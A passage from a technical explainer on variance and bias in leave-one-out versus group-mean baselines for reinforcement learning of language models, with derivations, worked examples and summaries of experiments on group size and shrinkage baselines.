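This update differs only in length from the leave-one-out update with a penalty weight of βK/(K − 1). Feng and colleagues set β to 0.01 and use groups of eight, so the effective weight in their comparison of whole attempts, without division by the standard deviation, is 0.0114. With groups of two, it would be 0.02. Adam does not correct the change in weight, because it rescales the reward and penalty gradients together and preserves their ratio.

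The effect is small at common group sizes, but it can confound experiments on group size. Raising K from 4 to 16 at a fixed β lowers the effective weight from 1.33β to 1.07β, so the run with larger groups also has a 20% weaker penalty. A trainer can avoid this by using leave-one-out, by setting the weight to β(K − 1)/K, or by subtracting the penalty from each response's reward before computing the baseline. The last option shrinks the reward and the penalty together.

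### Lower error without a better signal

The biased estimate can be better by one common measure. In the two-response example with p = 0.5 and K = 2, the true gradient is 0.25(1, −1), with a squared length of 0.125.

| Responses drawn | Probability | Leave-one-out estimate | Group-mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct or two wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.50(1, −1) | 0.25(1, −1) |
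| Average | | 0.25(1, −1) | 0.125(1, −1) |

The leave-one-out estimate is unbiased, but each estimate is off by ±0.25(1, −1), so its mean squared error is 0.125. The group-mean estimate is exact whenever the two responses differ. Its mean squared error is 0.0625, half from squared bias and half from variance.

Halving the estimate reduces its error because it removes more error from variance than it adds through bias. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1 before and after halving, since rescaling an estimate doesn't change that ratio.

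More generally, let V be the variance of the leave-one-out estimate, and multiply that estimate by a constant c. The mean squared error becomes

(1 − c)² ‖g‖² + c² V.

With c = 1 − 1/K, this is lower than V whenever the signal-to-noise ratio of the leave-one-out estimate is below 2K − 1. Han and Hu give an exact formula for V, which in the two-response example at p = 0.5 comes to 1/(4K(K − 1)). The errors are then:

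| K | Signal-to-noise ratio, both | Error, leave-one-out | Error, group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0208 | 0.0195 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0045 | 0.0054 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |

When K is 5 or more, the leave-one-out estimate has the lower error because too little noise remains for the shrinkage to help. For language models, however, the noise that Huang and colleagues measured puts the signal-to-noise ratio far below 2K − 1 for any K, so the group mean has the lower error.

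Lower error is a poor reason to prefer the group-mean baseline. At such noise levels, an estimate that is always zero would have a far lower error than either, but the model would learn nothing from it. Error is lowest when c = SNR/(1 + SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the leave-one-out estimate. Under the bound from *h1* on progress per step, the learning rate should be multiplied by the same factor to account for noise. Shrinking the estimate is equivalent to lowering the learning rate, so it gains nothing once the learning rate suits the noise.

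With unequal groups, the shrinkage might help by giving less weight to small groups, whose estimates are noisier, but 1 − 1/K is a crude way to do this. When noise dominates and its variance falls roughly as 1/K, the weights that minimise each group's error are nearly proportional to K. A group of 4 would then get about a quarter of the weight of a group of 16, whereas 1 − 1/K gives it four fifths. Averaging over more prompts also reduces the noise but not the reweighting. If the small groups are mostly late turns or tasks on which many attempts break off, the model keeps learning too little from those cases.

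## The leave-one-out correction

Leave-one-out restores the missing share of the gradient by taking each response's own reward out of its baseline. It requires no extra responses, only a group of at least two. For each prompt, the trainer:

1. draws K responses independently from the current policy and obtains their rewards
2. sets the baseline for response i to the mean of the other rewards, b_i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j
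3. subtracts it to get the advantage, R_i − b_i
4. averages the K products of advantage and score, ĝ = (1/K) Σ (R_i − b_i) s_i.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

| Response | Reward | Other rewards | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The estimate is (1/6)(s₁ − s₂ − s₃ + s₄). In the two-response example, the correct response's score minus the wrong response's score is (1, −1) for any p, so the estimate is (1/3)(1, −1).

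### Why the shared rewards cause no bias

Every reward in the group appears in the baselines of all the other responses, so the K terms of the estimate are not independent of one another. To check for bias, take a single term and multiply it out:

E[(R_i − b_i) s_i] = E[R_i s_i] − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} E[R_j s_i].

The first expectation is g, and every E[R_j s_i] is zero because responses i and j are separate draws, as with the group mean. Each term therefore has expected value g. The mean of the K terms does too, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated.

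Mnih and Rezende (2016), in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, prove a more general result by fixing the other samples. Any function of them is then constant with respect to response i, and a constant baseline causes no bias. Using the median of the other rewards as the baseline would therefore also cause no bias.

We can check the result in the two-response example with p = 0.5 and K = 4, where the true gradient is (1/4)(1, −1).

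| Correct responses | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 1/2 | (1/4)(1, −1) |
| 2 | 3/8 | (1/3)(1, −1) |
| Average | | (1/4)(1, −1) |

The correlation does affect the variance. *VGAS*, a 2026 paper on steering diffusion models, notes that the variance of the averaged estimate contains cross terms because its baselines are coupled in this way. With K = 2 and p = 0.5, the two terms are always equal. Both are 0.5(1, −1) if the responses differ and zero if they match. Their average therefore has the same variance as each term, 0.125, whereas averaging two independent terms would halve it.

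### An average over pairs

Subtracting the mean of the other rewards is the same as averaging the differences from each of them:

R_i − b_i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (R_i − R_j).

Put this into the estimate and collect the two terms that involve the same pair. Response i contributes (R_i − R_j)s_i and response j contributes (R_j − R_i)s_j, which add up to (R_i − R_j)(s_i − s_j). There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so

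ĝ = average over all pairs of ½(R_i − R_j)(s_i − s_j).

Each pair pushes the policy towards the better response and away from the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 form six pairs, two of which are ties. The other four each contribute half the difference between the correct response's score and the wrong one's. Averaging over all six gives (1/6)(s₁ − s₂ − s₃ + s₄), as before. A group with m successes has m(K − m) pairs with unequal rewards, and a group whose responses all succeed or all fail has none.

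Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. A second-order U-statistic averages a symmetric function of two independent samples, called the kernel, over every pair. The ordinary sample variance is one, with the kernel ½(X_i − X_j)². If the kernel is unbiased for a single pair, the U-statistic is unbiased too, even though pairs share samples. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the leave-one-out gradient is a U-statistic with the kernel above. Their main analysis omits the division by the standard deviation, so it covers leave-one-out rather than GRPO as usually run.

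The classical theory of U-statistics, which Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948, splits such an average into uncorrelated parts. Here the split is

ĝ = (1/K) Σ (R_i − μ) s_i − (1/K) Σ (b_i − μ) s_i.

The first sum is the estimate we would get if we knew the true mean reward, and the second is the noise from estimating that mean. The noise averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the first sum, so their variances add. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the first sum equals the true gradient, (1/4)(1, −1), and the second sum adds (1/12)(1, −1).

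### The sample covariance of reward and score

As a sample covariance of reward and score, the estimate can take three forms, which Han and Hu show give the same number for every sample:

- Σ (R_i − R̄) s_i / (K − 1)
- Σ R_i (s_i − s̄) / (K − 1)
- Σ (R_i − R̄)(s_i − s̄) / (K − 1)

Here R̄ and s̄ are the group averages of the rewards and scores. The forms agree because deviations from an average add up to zero, so once either the rewards or the scores are centred, subtracting a constant from the other does not change the result.

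Adding a constant to every reward leaves the estimate unchanged for each sample, not only on average. Rewards of 101, 100, 100 and 101 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

Leave-one-out's use of a separate baseline for each prompt matters when the rewards come from a model of human preferences. Such a model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and its training loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change the loss, so the general level of the scores can differ arbitrarily between prompts. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 5 and 6 when the average over all prompts is 0. With that average as the baseline, the update reinforces both responses. Leave-one-out gives them advantages of −1 and 1.

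Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the estimate. *Long-MDR* (2026), which uses leave-one-out to train a 9-billion-parameter research agent, points out that the leave-one-out advantage keeps the scale of the reward gap, unlike the standardised GRPO advantage it is compared with. Prompts with larger gaps therefore have more influence on the update.

The covariance form also provides a different way to derive the estimator. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020), in *VarGrad*, study variational inference, where the task is to fit a tractable distribution to an intractable one. They obtain the leave-one-out gradient by differentiating half the sample variance of the log-ratio between the two distributions, with the samples held fixed. The same calculation works for a language model if the KL penalty is part of the reward. Write the penalised reward as R − β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref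 is the reference model. Dividing by −β gives

f = log π − log π_ref − R/β.

The gradient of f is the score s, so the gradient of half the sample variance of f is the sample covariance of f and s. Descending this gradient is the same as ascending the leave-one-out gradient of the penalised reward, up to a factor of β. At the optimal policy, f is equal for all responses, so every leave-one-out advantage is zero and the estimate has no noise.

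### From VIMCO to RLOO

Richter and colleagues trace the estimator to Salimans and Knowles (2014) and to a 2019 workshop paper by Kool and others. Between those papers, Mnih and Rezende took an important step by introducing VIMCO for models with hidden discrete variables. Its objective is the logarithm of an average over K samples, log((1/K) Σ f_i). In the simplest gradient estimate, the same number multiplies the score of every sample, so a good sample gets no more credit than a bad one in the same set.

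VIMCO gives each sample its own baseline by recalculating the objective with that sample's value replaced by an average of the others. Mnih and Rezende tried both arithmetic and geometric averages and found the geometric one slightly better. Without the logarithm, the arithmetic version becomes

(1/K) Σ f_i − (1/K)(Σ_{i≠j} f_i + b_j) = (1/K)(f_j − b_j),

which is the leave-one-out advantage divided by K.

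Lawson, Chiu and colleagues used the name "leave-one-out baseline" for a version of this idea in speech recognition (*Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference*, 2017). Kool, van Hoof and Welling applied it to models that plan routes for the travelling salesman problem (*Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, 2019). Drawing several routes for each map let the models learn from fewer maps, and the encoder had to process each map only once.

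*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models trained on human preferences and called it REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). The paper compared RLOO with REINFORCE using the average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline. That average doesn't depend on the prompt, whereas RLOO estimates the mean reward for each prompt.

They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

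| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO's win rate was 3.5 to 9.7 points higher than the moving average's. The baseline may not explain the whole gain, because RLOO also averages the gradient over several responses per prompt, which reduces noise by itself. Four responses did worse than two on the HH dialogues with Pythia, although a larger group should reduce noise. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

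Ahmadian and colleagues also compared RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes the model only on the best of the K responses. RLOO scored 0.8 to 9.9 points higher in all six comparisons at equal K. This is consistent with the pairwise form, in which the worse response in each pair also contributes to the update.

They argue that variance is a minor problem when training starts from a strong pretrained model, and that accepting bias to reduce it is a mistake. In their PPO runs, reward fell steadily as they relied more on the critic, which lowers variance but adds bias. That evidence doesn't count against the group mean, because a critic's errors can change the direction of the gradient, while the group mean only shortens each prompt's gradient.

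### Recent comparisons with GRPO

When groups are equal in size, the leave-one-out and group-mean updates differ only by the factor K/(K − 1), so a direct comparison would mostly measure the effect of step length. Experiments usually compare leave-one-out with GRPO instead, which subtracts the group mean but also divides by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that this division, not the choice of baseline, changes the objective.

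Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled of these experiments in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems for 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 responses per problem. Every response came from the current policy and they used no KL penalty, so RLOO and GRPO differed only in how they computed advantages. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

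| Reward | Method | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | RLOO | 41.0 | 58.8 |
| All tests passed | GRPO | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| Share of tests passed | RLOO | 40.8 | 57.1 |
| Share of tests passed | GRPO | 40.9 | 55.6 |

The largest gap is about six of the 403 test problems. Li and colleagues describe leave-one-out as less biased but noisier than GRPO. If so, the difference must come from dividing by the standard deviation, since changing only the baseline doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio.

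The gap was similarly small in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), which trained a model to find where to click on a screen. RLOO averaged 65.7% over three benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 65.3%.

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), which studies agents that search the web and write up what they find, RLOO clearly outperformed GRPO. In a separate run, Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, did not clearly improve on GRPO. The paper attributes RLOO's advantage mainly to its use of fresh responses, whereas the GRPO runs also learned from responses from an older version of the policy.

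### When the samples are not independent

The proof relies on E[R_j s_i] = 0, which holds because the responses are independent draws. Sampling without replacement breaks that independence. Its appeal is that it prevents duplicates, and a pair of identical responses adds nothing to the estimate because both have the same reward and score.

In the two-response example, drawing two responses without replacement always gives one correct and one wrong, so the leave-one-out estimate is always 0.5(1, −1). The true gradient is p(1 − p)(1, −1), which is at most 0.25(1, −1). At p = 0.9 it is 0.09(1, −1), so the estimate is more than five times as long as the true gradient. Averaging over more groups doesn't reduce this error because every group gives the same estimate.

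Two steps of the proof fail here. If the first response is wrong, the second must be correct, so the second reward depends on the first score and their product no longer averages to zero. The second response also doesn't follow the policy's own distribution: at p = 0.9, it is wrong nine times out of ten instead of one. A trainer that redraws every repeated response has the same problem, because this is also sampling without replacement.

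Kool and colleagues corrected for this with importance weights. Their sampler adds random noise to the log-probability of every possible response and keeps the K highest totals. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing responses one at a time and excluding those already drawn. (For sequences, a search procedure finds the top K without listing every possibility.) The highest total that misses the cut sets a threshold κ. Each selected response then gets the weight

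w = π(y)/q(y),

where q(y) is the probability that its total would exceed κ. A likely response enters the sample almost every time, so its weight is close to its own probability. An unlikely response that gets in has a larger weight relative to its probability, to make up for the times it misses the cut.

The baseline is the weighted sum of all the rewards in the sample, B = Σ wR, which includes the judged response's own reward. To cancel the resulting bias, they multiply that reward by 1 − π(y) + w before subtracting B. The full estimate is

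ĝ = Σ w s [R(1 − π(y) + w) − B].

When the sample contains both responses in the two-response example, q is 1, so the weights are p and 1 − p. The correction factor is 1 for both responses, and B is p. The estimate is then p(1 − p)(1, −1), which equals the true gradient.

In larger problems, the weights add up to 1 only on average, and variation in their total adds noise to the estimate. Kool and colleagues also tried normalising by totals of the weights. This lowers the variance but biases the estimate, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages.

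Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, reduced the noise without that bias. They average the importance-weighted estimate over all the thresholds that could have produced the same set of responses, which never increases the variance. They also construct a baseline that includes the judged response's own reward but still averages to μ whichever response is being judged. It therefore contributes μE[s] = 0 to the expected gradient, so full independence is sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased gradient.

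Sampling without replacement helps more when independent samples would often repeat. Kool and colleagues measured gradient noise in a model that compresses images into discrete codes, using four samples. With 100 possible codes, the log variance was 6.29 without replacement and 6.65 for ordinary leave-one-out. With 10²⁰ possible codes, the figures were 7.05 and 7.06. Long responses from a language model rarely repeat word for word, so independent sampling with the plain leave-one-out baseline gives up little of the variance reduction and needs no weights.

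## How variance depends on the number of samples per prompt

The leave-one-out estimate is unbiased for any group of two or more responses, but its variance depends strongly on the group size K. A larger group reduces variance because the update averages over more responses and compares each one with a better estimate of the mean reward μ. But if the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, which increases the variance from sampling prompts.

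### The exact variance

Write r_i = R_i − μ for the amount by which a reward exceeds the true mean. The split from the theory of U-statistics then reads

ĝ = (1/K) Σ r_i s_i − (1/(K(K − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} r_j s_i.

The two sums are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

The first sum has K independent terms, each with average g, so its variance is (E[(R − μ)²‖s‖²] − ‖g‖²)/K.

For the second, collect the terms by pairs. Responses i and j contribute r_j s_i + r_i s_j, which averages to zero. Contributions from different pairs are uncorrelated, because their product always contains a factor that averages to zero and is independent of the rest. The expected squared length for one pair is

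E‖r_j s_i + r_i s_j‖² = 2σ²E‖s‖² + 2‖g‖².

The last term comes from the cross product, where r_i s_i and r_j s_j each average to g. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and squaring the factor in front gives 1/(K²(K − 1)²). The total is

V_K = (E[(R − μ)²‖s‖²] − ‖g‖²)/K + (‖g‖² + σ²E‖s‖²)/(K(K − 1)).

Han and Hu obtain the same formula from the known variance of a sample covariance. The first term is the variance that remains with the expected-reward baseline. The second is the variance added by estimating μ, and it falls roughly as 1/K².

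The formula simplifies if score length is unrelated to reward and ‖g‖² is negligible. Both numerators then equal A = σ²E‖s‖², and the variance is A/(K − 1). With the true mean it would be A/K. Estimating the mean therefore multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1), which is 2 at K = 2, 1.14 at K = 8 and 1.07 at K = 16. This gives the same variance as using the true mean with one fewer response per prompt.

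In the two-response example, the numerators are 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² and 4p²(1 − p)², which equal 0.1152 and 0.0324 at p = 0.9. The table also covers the earlier policy with ten correct and ten wrong responses, which has the same success rate. Each ratio compares leave-one-out with the expected-reward baseline.

| K | Variance, 2 responses | Ratio | Variance, 20 responses | Ratio | K/(K − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
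| 2 | 0.0738 | 1.28 | 0.0884 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.0315 | 1.09 | 0.0302 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.0150 | 1.04 | 0.0131 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

When there are only two possible responses and p = 0.9, the true mean is a poor baseline, so estimating it adds relatively little noise. At p = 0.5, the true mean gives the exact gradient, so all of the leave-one-out noise comes from estimating it. With 20 possible responses, the ratio is already close to K/(K − 1).

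Han and Hu also work out when a fixed baseline b would have lower variance than leave-one-out. Under the same simplifying assumptions, their condition becomes

|b − μ| < σ/√(K − 1).

The right-hand side is the standard error of the mean of the other K − 1 rewards, so a fixed baseline is better only if it is closer to μ than the sample mean typically is. For rewards of 0 or 1, using no baseline (b = 0) meets this condition when p is below 1/K. With four responses per prompt, leave-one-out is therefore noisier than no baseline on problems that the model solves less than a quarter of the time.

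### A better baseline or more averaging

Zhou and colleagues measured these errors on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They wrote 500 arithmetic questions and gave correct answers a reward of 1. They then estimated the average gradient over all the questions with no baseline, with the leave-one-out baseline, and with the true mean reward as the baseline. They repeated this with groups of 4 to 64 responses for the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model with worked examples in its prompt.

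In every case, mean squared error was largest with no baseline and smallest with the true mean. Leave-one-out was close to the true mean at K = 8 and almost indistinguishable from it at K = 32 and 64. This agrees with the K/(K − 1) rule, which predicts 14% extra noise at K = 8, 3% at 32 and 1.6% at 64. All three errors kept falling as the groups grew, so most of the gain from very large groups must come from averaging more samples.

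*Le Critique* uses this distinction to compare group baselines with value models. For rewards of 0 or 1, the variance of the leave-one-out baseline is p(1 − p)/(K − 1). At p = 0.5, doubling K from 8 to 16 lowers the baseline's typical error from 0.19 to 0.13. The variance of the gradient falls from A/7 to A/15, a factor of 2.14, of which averaging over twice as many samples contributes a factor of 2 and the better baseline only 1.07.

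A trainer that uses a value model gets the same benefit from averaging if it also draws several responses per prompt. *Le Critique* therefore argues that much larger groups would probably not favour the group mean over a value model. It did not test this, since its experiments use groups of at most eight.

A value model can also lower its prediction partway through a response, for instance after a fatal mistake, whereas a group baseline is the same for every token, however many samples are in the group.

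### Dividing a fixed number of responses

A training batch contains many prompts, each with its own true gradient g_x. The trainer wants the average of g_x over all prompts, so the choice of prompts is another source of noise. Let τ² be the variance of g_x between prompts, and let A now be the average of σ²E‖s‖² over prompts. If the batch has N responses in groups of K, it covers N/K prompts, and its variance is about

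(K/N)(τ² + A/(K − 1)) = [Kτ² + A·K/(K − 1)]/N.

The first term grows with K because larger groups leave fewer prompts. The second shrinks towards A as the baseline improves. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives τ² = A/(K − 1)², so the best group size is

K = 1 + √(A/τ²).

The best group size does not depend on the total N. If all prompts produce gradients in similar directions, τ² is small and large groups are best. Smaller groups are better for a varied mixture of tasks.

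Suppose A is 49 times τ². The best group size is then 8.

| K | Variance × N/τ² | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | +56% |
| 4 | 69.3 | +8% |
| 8 | 64.0 | best |
| 16 | 68.3 | +7% |
| 32 | 82.6 | +29% |
| 64 | 113.8 | +78% |

Halving or doubling the best K raises the variance by less than 10%, so a rough estimate of A/τ² is enough to choose K. Groups of two have high variance because half of their within-prompt noise comes from the baseline.

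### When one response per prompt is best

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that, for a fixed total number of responses, the variance is lowest with one response per prompt. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it also compares one response per prompt with eight, keeping the total number of responses the same. Eight per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains, where we expect τ² to be larger.

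The results agree once we separate the baseline from the group. Suppose the trainer gets its baseline from somewhere else, with a mean squared error of e². If the ratio e²/σ² is about the same for all prompts, the batch variance is

[Kτ² + A(1 + e²/σ²)]/N.

Now K appears only in the first term, so one response per prompt is best. With leave-one-out, e² is σ²/(K − 1), and substituting this gives the earlier formula again. For a fixed N, larger groups reduce the noise only because they improve the baseline.

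In the example with A = 49τ², sampling one response per prompt gives a variance of 50 + 49e²/σ² in the units of the table. This is lower than the best leave-one-out group's variance of 64 if e² is below 0.29σ². For a prompt with p = 0.5, the baseline could be off by up to about 0.27 and the variance would still be lower.

Such a baseline can require extra sampling. In their test, Choi and colleagues computed it from eight responses per prompt that they had generated beforehand and left out of the sampling budget. If the trainer had to generate those eight afresh for every update, it would generate nine responses for each one it learned from. For the same total number of generated responses, the variance would then be about 505, eight times that of leave-one-out with K = 8.

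Their training method, POISE, needs less compute to get its baseline. A linear regression predicts the expected reward from the language model's internal activations and from how uncertain the model was about the tokens it chose. Since those features depend on the response, POISE draws two responses per prompt and uses the features of each to predict the baseline for the other. If the prediction is good, this avoids most of the noise that leave-one-out has at K = 2. When trained with equal compute on problems from six domains, POISE performed better and had lower gradient variance than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which used eight responses per prompt.

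### Group sizes in training runs

Zhou and colleagues extend the calculation from gradients to trained policies. They bound the gap between the final policy and the best possible one, and show that the bound depends on the group size K through nearly the same expression as above. The bound is smallest when K is approximately √(A/τ²), with A and τ² replaced by their largest values over all parameter settings. They conclude that the best K does not depend on the budget or the number of updates.

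The proof assumes that the gradient can be small only when the policy is nearly optimal. The two-response example violates this, because its gradient vanishes at p = 0 as well as at p = 1. Also, the group size that minimises an upper bound doesn't necessarily give the best policy.

To test the prediction, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per update and group sizes from 4 to 128. They ran each setting five times. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at four of the five checkpoints, all but the one at 200 updates. However, most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant.

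This is roughly what the variance formula predicts. If 32 is the best group size, A/τ² is 31² = 961. Variance would then be less than 2% higher than at 32 for groups of 16 or 64, and about 8% higher for groups of 8 or 128. Only groups of 4 would have a substantial increase, of 26%. Five runs are unlikely to reveal the smaller differences.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems, with three different budgets. The table gives test accuracy (%).

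| Responses per update | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The best K is 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest, but each number comes from a single run. In the first row, groups of 8 scored about two points lower than groups of 4 and almost three lower than groups of 16, which a smooth trade-off would not produce. If chance can move a result that far, the table is weak evidence for which K is best.

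In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, using about 120,000 hours on H200 GPUs. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and varied the group size from 8 to 2,048 and the number of prompts per update from 32 to 1,024. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

The first experiments fixed the number of prompts per update at 32 and compared runs that had generated the same total number of responses. Runs with small groups improved faster at first because they made more updates, but they levelled off sooner, so the best group size rose with the total number of responses. It levelled off at about 512 responses per prompt on problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and at a smaller size on problems that it solved at most one time in 16.

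That comparison trades group size against the number of updates, which the formula for a single batch doesn't cover. A second set of runs is closer to the formula's setting because it held the number of responses per update fixed. As training got longer, the best K still rose on the easier problems, with fewer prompts per update, but went up and down on the hard ones.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the preference for large groups to interference, where an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. At equal compute, runs with K = 128 had more even success rates across the easier problems than runs with K = 8, and they left fewer hard problems completely unsolved. Overfitting also matters, since these runs went through the same few thousand problems many times. When the training set shrank from 6,000 problems to 500, the best K levelled off at 256 instead of 512. The variance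 formula includes neither effect because it treats every batch as a fresh draw of prompts and considers only one update at a time.

The best group size also depended on the goal. On easier problems, larger groups mainly increased the share of problems on which all four test attempts succeeded. On hard problems, they mainly increased the share on which at least one of the four succeeded.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 responses per prompt on GSM8K. The model learned faster per training example with 64 responses, but early in training it learned faster per unit of computation with 5. Both settings reached similar peak performance.

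In these studies, the best group size ranges from 32 to 512, depending on the model, the problems and the length of training. Most trainers use smaller groups because generating responses takes a lot of compute. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou et al., 2025) reports that 2, 4 or 8 responses per prompt are typical, and that even large industrial runs rarely use more than 32. The noise in the baseline is worth reducing when groups are that small.

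### Borrowing from other prompts

With K = 2, the leave-one-out baseline is a single reward. If it is 0, that is weak evidence about this prompt, and the average reward over the rest of the batch may be a better guide. Zeng and colleagues combine the two:

b = (1 − λ) × (mean of the other rewards for this prompt) + λ × (mean reward of the other prompts).

The idea comes from a result in statistics known as Stein's paradox. When we estimate three or more means at once from normally distributed data, pulling every sample average towards a common value reduces the total squared error, even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. Rewards of 0 or 1 aren't normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derive the best λ directly. Let v be the average error variance of the leave-one-out mean, which is the average of σ² divided by K − 1. Let d² be the variance of the true mean reward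 between prompts. For a batch of B prompts,

λ = ((B − 1)/B) · v/(v + d²).

The baseline relies more on other prompts when the group is small or when prompts are about equally difficult. The trainer estimates v and d² for each prompt from the rewards on the other prompts, so a response's own reward never enters its baseline and the gradient remains unbiased.

A large batch with an average success rate of 0.5, an average σ² of 0.15 and a d² of 0.10 shows how much this can help. The noise columns show the within-prompt variance relative to the expected-reward baseline, assuming score length is unrelated to reward and similar across prompts.

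| K | λ | Noise, leave-one-out | Noise, shrinkage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 2% |

The benefit is large at K = 2 and almost gone by K = 8. Using only the batch mean (λ = 1) would beat leave-one-out at K = 2, where v is 0.15 and d² is 0.10, but not at K = 4, where v is 0.05.

Zeng and colleagues measured larger reductions in gradient variance during training, of 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% in four experiments. A better baseline can't explain the 67% reduction by itself, because even the true mean would remove only 1/K of the leave-one-out variance, which is 25% at K = 4 and 50% at K = 2. They compared separate training runs, so the models probably differed, and a more consistent model produces less noisy gradients with any baseline.

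In their most systematic comparison, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with several baselines, using five random seeds for each. Shrinkage reached 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% accuracy with 2, 4 and 8 responses per prompt, while the best of the other baselines reached 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. As the formula predicts, baselines that average over the whole batch did relatively well with two responses, and those that average within the prompt did better with eight. If lower variance were the only cause of shrinkage's advantage, the advantage should have fallen as the number of responses grew, but it did not. When they trained larger models on competition maths with four responses per prompt, shrinkage also improved on leave-one-out by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms.

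*Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a similar mixture, which also gives more weight to other prompts when each prompt has few samples.

*Le Critique* mixes the leave-one-out mean with the prediction of a value model. Its method, TETHER, starts with the leave-one-out mean alone and shifts weight to the value model as that model's predictions improve. It fits the weight on earlier batches so that no reward affects its own baseline through the weight. With four or eight samples per prompt, TETHER earned more reward than the value model alone on all four tasks. It did better than the group mean on two tasks, about the same on one and worse on Sudoku.

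The other responses also contain more information than their average reward. In another experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, *Le Critique* gave the value model the other three responses in the group and their rewards. This outperformed both the group mean and an ordinary value model. Using the responses this way adds no bias, for the same reason that averaging their rewards adds none. But training and running a value model takes extra computation, and the comparison with the group mean did not give both methods equal computation.

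### Giving uncertain prompts more responses

A trainer can also reduce noise by varying K between prompts. A prompt that the model almost always or almost never solves has a small σ² and produces little noise, so some of its responses would be more useful for prompts with a larger σ².

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into an optimisation problem. They model the leave-one-out variance of a prompt as a/(K − 1), where a is proportional to p(1 − p), and minimise the sum over the batch for a fixed total number of responses. The solution is

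K = 1 + √(a/λ),

where λ is now a constant chosen to make the group sizes add up to the total. Beyond the first response, each prompt's share is proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

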